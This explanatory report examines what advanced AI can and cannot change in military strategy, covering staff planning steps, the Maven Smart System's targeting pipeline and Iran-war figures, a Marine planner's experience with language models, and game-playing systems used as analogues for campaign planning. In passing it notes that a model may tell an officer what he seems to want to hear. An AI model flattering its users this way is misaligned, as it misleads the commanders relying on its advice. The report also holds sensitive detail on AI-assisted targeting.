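# What advanced AI can and cannot change in military strategy

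## What strategy is and what is claimed for AI

Military strategy is the use of force and threats to reach a political aim. Rulers and generals make it, with the help of staffs who gather information, draw up plans and work out supplies. In the 2020s, armed forces have been handing parts of that staff work to artificial intelligence. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds expert staff at most planning work. Some analysts expect it to devise wars that no human staff would think of, perhaps including wars that one side wins before the other notices the fighting. Others think that war changes too fast, involves too much deceit and leaves too little data for a machine to master it.

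### From a river crossing to a war aim

Military writers sort war into levels, and the German attack on France in May 1940 shows all of them. Tactics is how units fight a single action. At Sedan, German infantry crossed the river Meuse in rubber boats while dive-bombers attacked the French guns on the other side. A campaign is a series of linked operations with one strategic objective. One German army group pushed into the Netherlands and Belgium and drew the best French and British divisions north to meet it. Meanwhile, most of the German tanks came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south, crossed the Meuse at Sedan and nearby, and drove to the Channel coast behind those divisions. Strategy is the top level, and Hitler's strategic aim was to get France out of the war and make Britain ready to come to terms. France signed an armistice after six weeks, but Britain fought on, so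 one of the most complete campaign victories of the century achieved only part of his aim.

American doctrine calls the level between tactics and strategy "operational". Commanders at this level link the two by choosing objectives that serve the strategic ones, putting events in order and keeping the forces supplied, according to the official definition in the notes to *MCDP 1*, the U.S. Marine Corps' basic manual.

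Progress at one level does not necessarily carry over to the next. In Schneider's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time. Drones that use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch, so that local jamming does not affect them, hit more than 80 percent of the time after about half an hour of pilot training. That is a very large tactical gain, but it does not determine where Ukraine should attack or what it should demand in peace negotiations.

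### Fog, friction and what stays the same

The two words that sceptics about military AI use most, fog and friction, come from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Fog is the commander's lack of reliable information, and friction is the tendency of simple things to go wrong. Both were present in the Ardennes in 1940, when French commanders discounted their pilots' reports of long German columns and the columns themselves jammed on the narrow forest roads.

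In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, adds a third idea from Clausewitz, that the enemy reacts, so nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty. The main cautionary example is Vietnam, where the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals didn't measure how long the Viet Cong were willing to keep fighting. When General Douglas Kinnard later studied the views of American commanders, only 2 percent thought the body count an effective measure. Gallitelli also retells an apocryphal Pentagon joke in which officials feed all their numbers into a computer, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and are told they won in 1965.

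Human staffs made that mistake without AI, so the story is better evidence against bad measures than against machines. Numbers can still be useful in war. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which supports using force ratios and similar measures as a guide to outcomes. Lawrence too, however, puts great weight on morale, surprise and leadership, which are hard to count.

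Officers usually count fog and friction, along with violence and political purpose, as part of war's *nature*, which they hold does not change. War's *character*, meaning its weapons, methods and organizations, changes all the time. The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* states that "the basic nature of war is constant" while means and methods evolve. NDU Press (2026), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, published a description of that changing character as competitive innovation, which now extends to the analytic models each side uses. The distinction is useful, but it settles less than people sometimes expect. Even if no machine will ever clear the fog, one side may see a little farther through it than the other, and commanders have won campaigns with smaller advantages.

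### How the machines learn

Modern AI runs on neural networks, which are many layers of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs come close to what its developers want, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Sometimes the developers supply examples, such as correctly labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, they instead supply a score that rewards some of the system's attempts, and the system shifts towards whatever was rewarded.

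*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes AI's progress at games. Around 2013 researchers trained networks to play Atari video games from the raw screen image, with no examples of human play, and in some games the networks beat human experts. In 2016 a system called AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go, well before many specialists thought it possible. Its successor, AlphaZero, improved by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, AlphaZero needed only hours to surpass people at chess, shogi and Go, and developed unorthodox strategies on the way.

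AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, describes the "Move 37 effect", a plan that is hard to counter because no human has seen it before, as the ultimate prize in AI support for commanders.

Pruet and colleagues conclude from these results that deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. Success is easy to measure in Go, since the rules are fixed and someone wins every game. Much of the argument between the two camps is about whether it can be measured in war.

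Large language models instead learn from vast amounts of text, at first by predicting what comes next, and can then write, reason and answer questions on almost any subject. A model with tools, such as a search engine, a map database or a program that runs simulations, can act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without instructions for each one. Since late 2024 developers have also let models use more computing time to reason before they answer. This immediately improved performance but, as Pruet and colleagues point out, made it harder to know what a particular model can do, because a model that fails a task in a minute may succeed with more time.

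Language models are trained on much of what people have written about war, while self-play systems learn by playing a game against themselves, without that writing. One might therefore expect language models to propose plausible plans that resemble published ones, and self-play to find more unusual plans, but only where someone has built a game that represents the military problem well enough.

Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but most writers on war use the term for AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official who also took part in Schneider's interview, doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment.

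### A test for military revolutions

In the 1980s Soviet theorists worried that American sensors and precision weapons would make their massed armies in Europe obsolete. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, generalized their idea into the "revolution in military affairs", a new combination of operations and organization, often driven by technology, that makes the previous way of fighting obsolete. Marshall insisted that technology makes such a revolution possible but does not produce one by itself.

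Owen Daniels applied the idea to AI in an analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The test has four parts, and the 1940 column of the table gives an example that meets it.

| Part of the test | Germany in 1940 | AI in the US and China, as Daniels judged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New technology | Fast tanks, radios, dive-bombers | Rapid but uneven progress; systems brittle outside their training conditions and open to manipulation |
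| New military systems | Tank units with radios and air support | Many early programmes, broader than they were deep; often too little clean data |
| New ways of operating | Speed and mechanized manoeuvre | Very little; AI as an addition to existing concepts |
| Changed organizations | Tank units separate from soldiers on foot | None |

Aircraft carriers show why the lower rows matter. The American and Japanese navies both had the best carriers and aircraft of their day. In Daniels's account, the American way of organizing and operating them ended the age of the battleship and gave the United States a decisive advantage.

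Daniels (2022) judged in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* that AI did not yet meet the test and was unlikely to in the near term. The paper was published on 21 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The upper half of the table is now badly out of date. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that the US Department of War issued a strategy on 9 January 2026 for rapidly integrating AI across warfighting and intelligence. In the war with Iran that year, American forces used AI-supported targeting to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to James Lacey's essay *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) in Small Wars Journal.

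The lower half has moved less clearly. A strategy document records an intention. American forces have tried to strike many targets quickly from the air since the Gulf War of 1991, and Daniels expected AI to speed up that kind of operation without overturning it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report from January 2026, still described research on how AI will change warfighting as in its early stages. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is "wired shut". He thinks the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it.

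### What the two camps claim

The strong claim is that AI will devise campaigns people would not, and may settle a war before it openly begins. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which imagines one state's military controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Rivals without an equivalent would be "outsmarted at every turn", much like mice at war with humans. The same AI could advise on both diplomacy and military strategy as a "virtual Bismarck". Amodei also raises the possibility that a state could take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response, though he allows that this may not be feasible.

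Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects AI to control the whole opening fight, with millions of drones and software agents acting faster than any person can follow. He expects the decisive battles to end before anyone has learned from experience. Yet he concedes that such systems may break down when they encounter something outside their training data, and that the loser may refuse to accept defeat.

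Some of the support for the strong claim comes from inventions rather than plans. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the superiority a state would hold if advanced AI gave it novel weapons, and perhaps cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's means of retaliation. A state with weapons like those might win with a mediocre plan. The narrower claim about strategy itself is that the better planner wins by a wide margin when both sides have roughly the forces they have now.

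Pruet and colleagues offer a mechanism for that. They define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead at which a planner can still reliably judge consequences, given realistic noise and limits on time and computing power. Some moves are traps that look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. A side whose horizon reaches past the trap can set it for an opponent whose horizon falls short. The Allied advance into Belgium in 1940 fits this description. It looked like the right answer to the German attack until German tanks appeared behind the Allied forces. The paper lists as an open question whether AI will surpass people at devising strategy, and what that would take.

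Sceptics reply that machine learning cannot achieve such skill in real conflict. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing before GPT-5 existed, argued in *Could GPT-5 revolutionize military strategy?* that wars change constantly and "cannot be perfectly simulated". The Daily Beast's *The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun* reports on a paper by two scholars, Hunter and Bowen. They argue that command requires several kinds of inference and the judgement to know when to use each, whereas narrow AI, by which they mean systems built for one kind of task, can only calculate. Their argument applies less well to the leading models of 2026, which are far less narrow.

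The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, raises a different objection, which applies even if AGI is achieved. Adversaries in war learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Weisiger also uses the fall of France as an example. If the Allied generals had recognised the German plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have found the best plan available in 1940, but that plan could still have failed.

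Two Chinese officers, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the country's National Defense University, discuss the same issues in "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", published on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. When two sides are very unequal, they write, the weaker may get no chance to act. They also ask, but do not answer, whether wargaming simulations could end wars before they begin. They expect AGI to reduce miscalculation, but also to create a new "artificial intelligence fog" for commanders, because its workings are opaque and nobody has experience of fighting with it.

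Rong and Hu agree with the sceptics on one point. They write that the science of war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of grasping the practical part. They give little argument for this, and it seems at odds with their closing advice to prepare for a surprise strike by an adversary's AGI. Perhaps they assume that human officers would supply the practical understanding that AGI lacks.

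Four questions separate the camps, and a person can consistently answer yes to some and no to others:

- Can AI find new plans, which experienced officers would have missed and which survive contact with an enemy who is trying to spoil them?
- Can it carry them out unseen? A war that ends before it openly begins needs preparations that the other side fails to notice or to connect.
- Can it learn without real wars to learn from? AlphaZero could play as many games as it liked.
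- How much would a better plan win, against an opponent who has fuel, ammunition, allies and possibly nuclear weapons, and who may decline to give up?

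## How a campaign is planned and which steps AI now does

Military staffs write campaign plans by following fixed steps, and AI is used much more in some of these steps than in others. American headquarters that command several services at once follow the Joint Planning Process. *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a guide from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, lists seven steps in the process. In the first, a political leader or senior commander starts the planning. The staff does most of its work in the other six.

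| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission analysis | Instructions from above, intelligence on the enemy, lists of available forces | A mission statement, the commander's intent (what the operation must achieve and why), working assumptions |
| Developing courses of action | The mission, the commander's guidance, a comparison of the two sides' strength | Several candidate plans, each with a sketch map and a short narrative |
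| Wargame | The candidate plans, the enemy's likely plans, estimates from each staff branch | Corrected plans, and a record of where each ran into trouble |
| Comparison | The wargame record and a set of criteria | Advantages and disadvantages of each plan, and usually a recommendation |
| Choice | The staff's recommendation | The commander's decision and an outline of the operation |
| Writing orders | The chosen course of action | A full plan or order that lower headquarters can carry out |

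The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists five tests that a course of action must pass. The force must be able to carry it out with the time, space and resources it has, and the expected gains must justify the expected losses. It must also achieve the task and its purpose, cover everything that needs doing, and differ from the other candidates. The last test matters more than it may seem, because staffs tend to draw up one plan they like and two weak alternatives.

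In the wargame, officers play both sides, working through each action, the enemy's reaction and the response to it. German commanders did this with the Ardennes attack in February 1940, and argued over whether the tanks should cross the Meuse at once or wait for the slower infantry. After the commander chooses a plan, the staff fills in the detail. At this point, a Naval War College workbook, *Military Joint Operational Planning Process* (2018), includes a synchronization matrix, a grid of what each force should be doing in each phase.

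### What AI does at each step

Mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which language models do well. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries.

During the Iran war, Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, sat its data scientists beside the officers running operations. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. One read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that affected the command's work, such as limits on the use of bases or airspace. Another produced the commander's morning summary of the past day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job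 that had taken four or five people hours. These figures come from the command's own data chief. Such applications do the easier half of mission analysis, and a staff still has to work out what its superiors really want.

The same Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can draft possible courses of action. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists creating, modelling, testing and ranking them among the AI-enabled tasks in targeting. In targeting, a course of action can be as small as which aircraft should hit which building, while a course of action for a campaign may involve several countries and months of supplies. Software that produces thousands of options for a strike may therefore be no use for planning a campaign.

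For larger plans, most of the public evidence comes from research and trials. In the Army's COA-GPT testbed, AI drafts courses of action and soldiers direct it, for example by drawing on a shared map. Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, and the Air Force's DASH experiments have also tested AI planners. At the wargame step, RUSI notes that the US military uses AI to generate variations of training scenarios far faster than people could. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven's users produced in the Iran war, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI wargamed any part of that campaign beforehand.

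Comparing options is easy to automate once someone has set the criteria and their weights. Maven already ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike this way. For a whole campaign, setting the weights is the difficult part, because a plan that ranks first when speed matters most may rank last when the commander cares more about casualties.

The choice officially stays with the commander. On 25 June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's release says the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the network is also meant to support operational planning under human supervision. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within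 seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department had set a July deadline for first demonstrations of Agent Network and six other priority projects. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed that deadline and had given no update on the projects by mid-August.

Orders have a standard format and repeat much of what the staff has already written, so language models can plausibly draft much of their text. RUSI reports that AI tools also help assign tasks to forces and synchronize their fire. This is part of the purpose of a synchronization matrix, but in a campaign the matrix also has to include fuel, ships and allies.

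Many officers have worked with poorer AI tools than the public can buy. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a paid AI model at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, or connect it to an inbox. Lack of access to better tools therefore explains some of what AI did not do for military staffs in 2026.

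### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, originally centered on software that spotted possible targets in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The fullest public description of the resulting platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It relies partly on Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents, so it is a better guide to what the system is built to do than to how accurate it is.

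The process starts with data feeds such as drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Older systems could not combine many of their formats, so analysts sometimes had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Maven puts the feeds on a single map and links them to records of real things, such as a particular facility or piece of equipment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalls that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same people would have about thirty times as many hours for analysis.

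Computer vision models, neural networks trained to recognize objects in images, then search the pictures. When a model finds something that looks like a target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. There are too many images for people to search them all. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

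Detections feed into a shared list of targets, along with other intelligence. AI tools can also help estimate harm to civilians, according to RUSI. Outdated records can lead to serious harm at this stage, as in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

A user who selects a target sees which weapons are within reach, and an algorithm proposes weapons and ranks them by factors such as flight time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that officers used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes a similar estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

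Maven's top layer is a set of language model tools that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Officers can use it to ask questions in ordinary English, upload documents for analysis, or build assistants for particular jobs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and suggest courses of action. This layer is the part of Maven closest to campaign planning, and the one whose contribution the public knows least about.

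The layer ran on Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the resulting blacklisting in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

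Maven has since moved to other models, as BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirms. In an interview on 11 October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones that users can download and run themselves) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Neither man gave measurements, and both had an interest in the switch going well.

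### What the published figures measure

Officials, Palantir and outside researchers have published a handful of numbers about Maven, most of them about targeting.

| Figure | Who reports it |
| --- | --- |
| 179 data sources in Central Command's version of Maven in 2024 | Manson, in the book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS |
| About 20 people matching a targeting cell of more than 2,000 | An assessment of exercises held in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS |
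| More than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | CSIS |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Stanley, quoted by Breaking Defense |
| About 20 billion tokens on the peak day | A Pentagon spokesperson, to Breaking Defense |
| 1,000 strikes planned by one person in four hours, instead of 50 people in two weeks | Sankar of Palantir, reported by Stan |

The staffing comparison is the best evidence of a real gain. The smaller cell belonged to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and the larger one handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and computers and networks improved a great deal in the intervening years, largely for reasons unrelated to AI. Maven alone probably doesn't account for a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the reduction it did produce is unlikely to have been small.

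Accounts of the first day in Iran differ on how much the pace of strikes increased and on what AI did. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. That war also predates Maven, so the two comparisons must use different baselines. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the Washington Post for the claim that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. CSIS claims only that Maven helped to strike them. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets, and RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear.

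Sankar's figure of 1,000 strikes planned by one person in four hours allows a little over 14 seconds for each. That is long enough to accept a recommendation but too short to examine it. Sankar describes targeting as a process, and other people may check the targets before or afterwards. If the figure is right, careful oversight has to happen at one of those other stages.

American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, roughly a third of the number on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry, citing Manson's book, put targeting capacity at 5,000 targets a day. If that is roughly right, finding and processing targets no longer limited the air campaign. Aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting are more likely limits, and a faster targeting cell can do little to increase any of them.

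The token figure measures how much text language models read and wrote, where a token is a word or part of a word. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user gets through up to 250,000 tokens a day, which would make 20 billion the work of 80,000 such users. That is close to CSIS's estimate of the number of Maven users at the time. Far fewer people may have been responsible, because one agent working through a large archive can use more tokens than a person typing questions all day. Maven clearly became part of daily staff work, and its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, but neither token use nor the number of users shows whether the plans were better.

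There are no comparable figures for campaign design. The closest substitute is Stanley's admission, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its supply data all the way back to procurement. It needs that connection to work out what to do today to prepare for a fight lasting 90, 120 or 180 days, which is much more a campaign planner's problem than a targeting officer's.

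Campaign plans are secret, so AI may have contributed more to them than anyone has disclosed. The public may also learn less in future. In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and experts quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged it to share the kind of information the old office used to supply.

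### Can a machine decide what matters most?

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how staff at U.S. Forces Japan used AI for campaign design while working on a plan for the command's transformation. Denzel, a Marine Corps officer and planner there, wrote it in a personal capacity in February 2026. The staff mostly used Maven on classified networks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

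With the AI, the planners could produce coherent drafts with little effort. They could ask for a new framing of the command's roles, see where it failed, and ask for another. Every framing failed somewhere, because the headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, and deal in policy and diplomacy, and no single framing fitted all of that. The planners eventually advised the commander to stop looking for one and accept three roles with separate missions and functions. Denzel thinks the AI helped them see this sooner.

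Denzel argues more broadly that AI improves ordinary plans but doesn't supply their most important part, because "algorithms cannot decide what deserves priority". Campaigns succeed when someone favours one objective and accepts losses on the others. In Denzel's experience, language models tend to balance the objectives, which hides the fact that nobody has chosen between them. Better data or prompts won't help, because priorities aren't in the data and a commander has to set them.

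The case doesn't quite support that sentence. By Denzel's account, the AI's frames usually failed by favouring one role and subordinating another, so the models produced priorities that the planners judged wrong. The humans left the three roles unranked. That may well have been wise, but it makes this a poor example of people setting a priority that a machine could not. Denzel also doesn't report comparing the results with those of a staff working without AI, or giving a model the commander's priorities and asking for a deliberately lopsided plan.

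"What matters most" also covers two different problems, one of forecasting and one of values, and the German plan of 1940 involved both. Putting most of the tanks in the Ardennes was a choice of main effort, and it rested on a forecast that they could get through the forest and over the river before the French reacted. Nobody could prove this forecast beforehand, including the German generals, several of whom thought the plan reckless. The lack of proof is therefore no reason to think that people will always make better forecasts than machines. How many German lives a French defeat was worth was a question about values, and more intelligence reports would not have answered it for a machine or a general.

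Denzel has found a weakness in how the models available on a classified network by early 2026 handle choices like the Ardennes, but it may not last. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could explain the tendency toward balance, and different training or instructions could change it. Conveying the commander's wishes to the AI may be harder. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, Marathe, a researcher on the COA-GPT team, calls communicating intent across a team of soldiers and machines a major scientific hurdle. Commanders often don't know exactly what they would give up until they face a particular loss, so an AI that has only their written guidance will have to guess.

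An article from Harvard's Belfer Center is more optimistic than Denzel, proposing that AI agents could open up new options in war planning and reduce groupthink and favour-chasing. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a problem that Denzel's argument underrates. Human staffs also produce balanced plans, often because every branch wants its own line of effort in the document, and Denzel concedes that this impulse is older than AI. A model doesn't belong to a branch, so it lacks that incentive, but it may tell the officer using it what that officer seems to want to hear.

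On questions of value, AI's role is limited mainly by decisions about who should have authority. A government could tell an AI to rank its war aims and would get a ranking. The objection is that someone has to answer for the objectives given up and the people lost with them, and a machine can't be dismissed, voted out or put on trial. That is a good reason to leave the choice with commanders and the politicians above them, but it won't stop a government that cares less about accountability, or fears losing to a faster opponent, from giving the choice to an AI.

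A rule that humans must decide does not ensure that they do. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision, even while everyone agreed that judgement cannot be automated. Kane and Chaudhry worry about the same deference in targeting, where an articulate answer with precise coordinates can lead people to trust it. Denzel wants staffs to give the commander several AI-generated framings and explain where each one fails, so that it is clear there is still a choice to make.

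## How a machine can find a plan that people would not

The language models that Denzel's planners used had learned about campaigns from text. Another kind of software finds plans by trying them out. It needs a description of the situation, a list of the actions open to each side, a simulator that works out what happens when both sides act, and a way to score the result. A search procedure then runs many sequences of actions through the simulator and keeps the ones that score best.

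### A campaign in three moves

This invented campaign is small enough to check by hand. Blue has five battalions on a hill, and Red has four in a nearby port. Blue has three moves, and in each its whole force can go to or stay at the hill, the port or some woods. If it meets a Red force, the larger force destroys the smaller one and loses the same number of battalions, while equal forces destroy each other. Red's only rule is to send two battalions from the port to occupy the hill if it is empty after Blue moves. Blue gets 10 points for holding the port, 3 for holding the hill and 1 for each surviving battalion.

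| Blue's plan | Score after the first move | Score after the third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on the hill | 8 | 8 |
| Attack the port at once and hold it | 11 | 11 |
| Withdraw to the woods, attack the port, hold it | 5 | 13 |

Blue's withdrawal lures Red, and Blue then attacks two battalions instead of four. Someone who judged each move by the position right after it would reject the withdrawal first, because it gives up the high ground for no immediate gain. A search that scores only the end of the campaign does not penalize the withdrawal for that early loss. Of the 27 possible sequences, three reach 13 points, and in all three Blue abandons the hill before attacking.

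A good officer would find this plan without a computer, since luring a garrison out is a very old trick. Machines gain their advantage as the problem grows. With ten options per move and twenty moves, there are 10²⁰ sequences, too many for any staff to consider or for a computer to run one by one, so programs sample them. *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (Breaking Defense, 2023) describes one method, Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program follows branches step by step, works out which tend to lead to victory, and trims the rest.

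The winning plan also works only if Red follows the rule set for it. If a real Red commander ignored the hill and used the pause to bring one more battalion into the port, Blue would attack five battalions with five and lose everything.

### Learning by self-play

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks. The networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, so the search could skip most of the tree. AlphaGo also used a database of 30 million moves by human experts to estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. The estimate for move 37 was 1 in 10,000, according to Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), but the search still chose it. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games, and *Learning to Play* reports that self-play is faster than training first on grandmasters' games.

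*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that systems trained by reward can do more than fill in the gaps between their training examples, because they are rewarded for whatever wins, whether or not anyone has played it before. Some researchers doubt that a trained model can do this. One of the paper's examples is Libratus, which beat champion poker players in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. Some were twenty times the size of the pot.

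StarCraft II, in which players build up armies and can see only part of the map, is closer to war. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at any moment. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level after training in a league of opponents, some of which were trained only to exploit the others' weaknesses. Dario Wünsch, a professional player, said AlphaStar used strategies he had never thought of.

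Developers have to train systems for Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, on human games as well as self-play, because a system trained only by self-play behaves in ways that human partners do not expect. Meta did this with Cicero in 2022. A military planner would face the same difficulty in a campaign that depends on allies, who have to understand the plan well enough to do their part.

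Hidden information used to be the main obstacle. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold only 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can do so in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind spent years and millions of dollars on Stratego, and the best human players still outplayed its program.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a game-playing system that cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network learns by self-play to propose moves and predict who will win. A second network is trained on those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. During a game, the system generates many likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts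 towards the moves that did best across all of them.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. They played over three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos did not adapt to his play. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against it and won two.

The strongest result in a game of moving armies comes from Generals.io, in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own squares and the ones next to them. The rules reward feints, and a player can send an army around the enemy unseen to strike an undefended base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a fairly small network for seven days on four graphics chips, with no human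 games and a reward based only on winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

At first this reward was too rare to learn from, because an untrained network almost never finds the enemy's base by chance. The researchers therefore began by placing the two bases a few squares apart, and moved them farther apart as the network improved. Someone training a machine to plan campaigns would have a similar problem, since a war involves thousands of decisions but has only one final result.

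### Language models that propose plans for a simulator to test

A self-play system can only combine the actions on its list, whereas a language model can suggest others, such as paying a neighbouring state to close its airspace. The simulator would still have to model the effects of that payment, which most combat simulators cannot do.

The Army's *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) is an early example of this second route. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission to cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective, along with the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine. The model wrote a plan within seconds, giving each unit a single order, and a modified version of StarCraft II simulated the result. Blue, the model's side, scored 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and each of its own units that crossed a bridge, and lost 10 for each of its own units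 that was killed or sent back across.

On average, COA-GPT's plans scored higher than systems trained by reinforcement learning on the same battle, one of which had needed 112,000 practice battles. After two rounds of fixed human advice, such as sending both aviation units against the enemy's, COA-GPT's best version scored 3.4 percent lower than a human expert who steered the units throughout.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units could not receive new orders during the battle. The scoring may have hidden how serious these losses were, because a unit that crossed a bridge and then died scored zero overall, the same as one that stayed safely behind. A plan could therefore lose many units and still score well.

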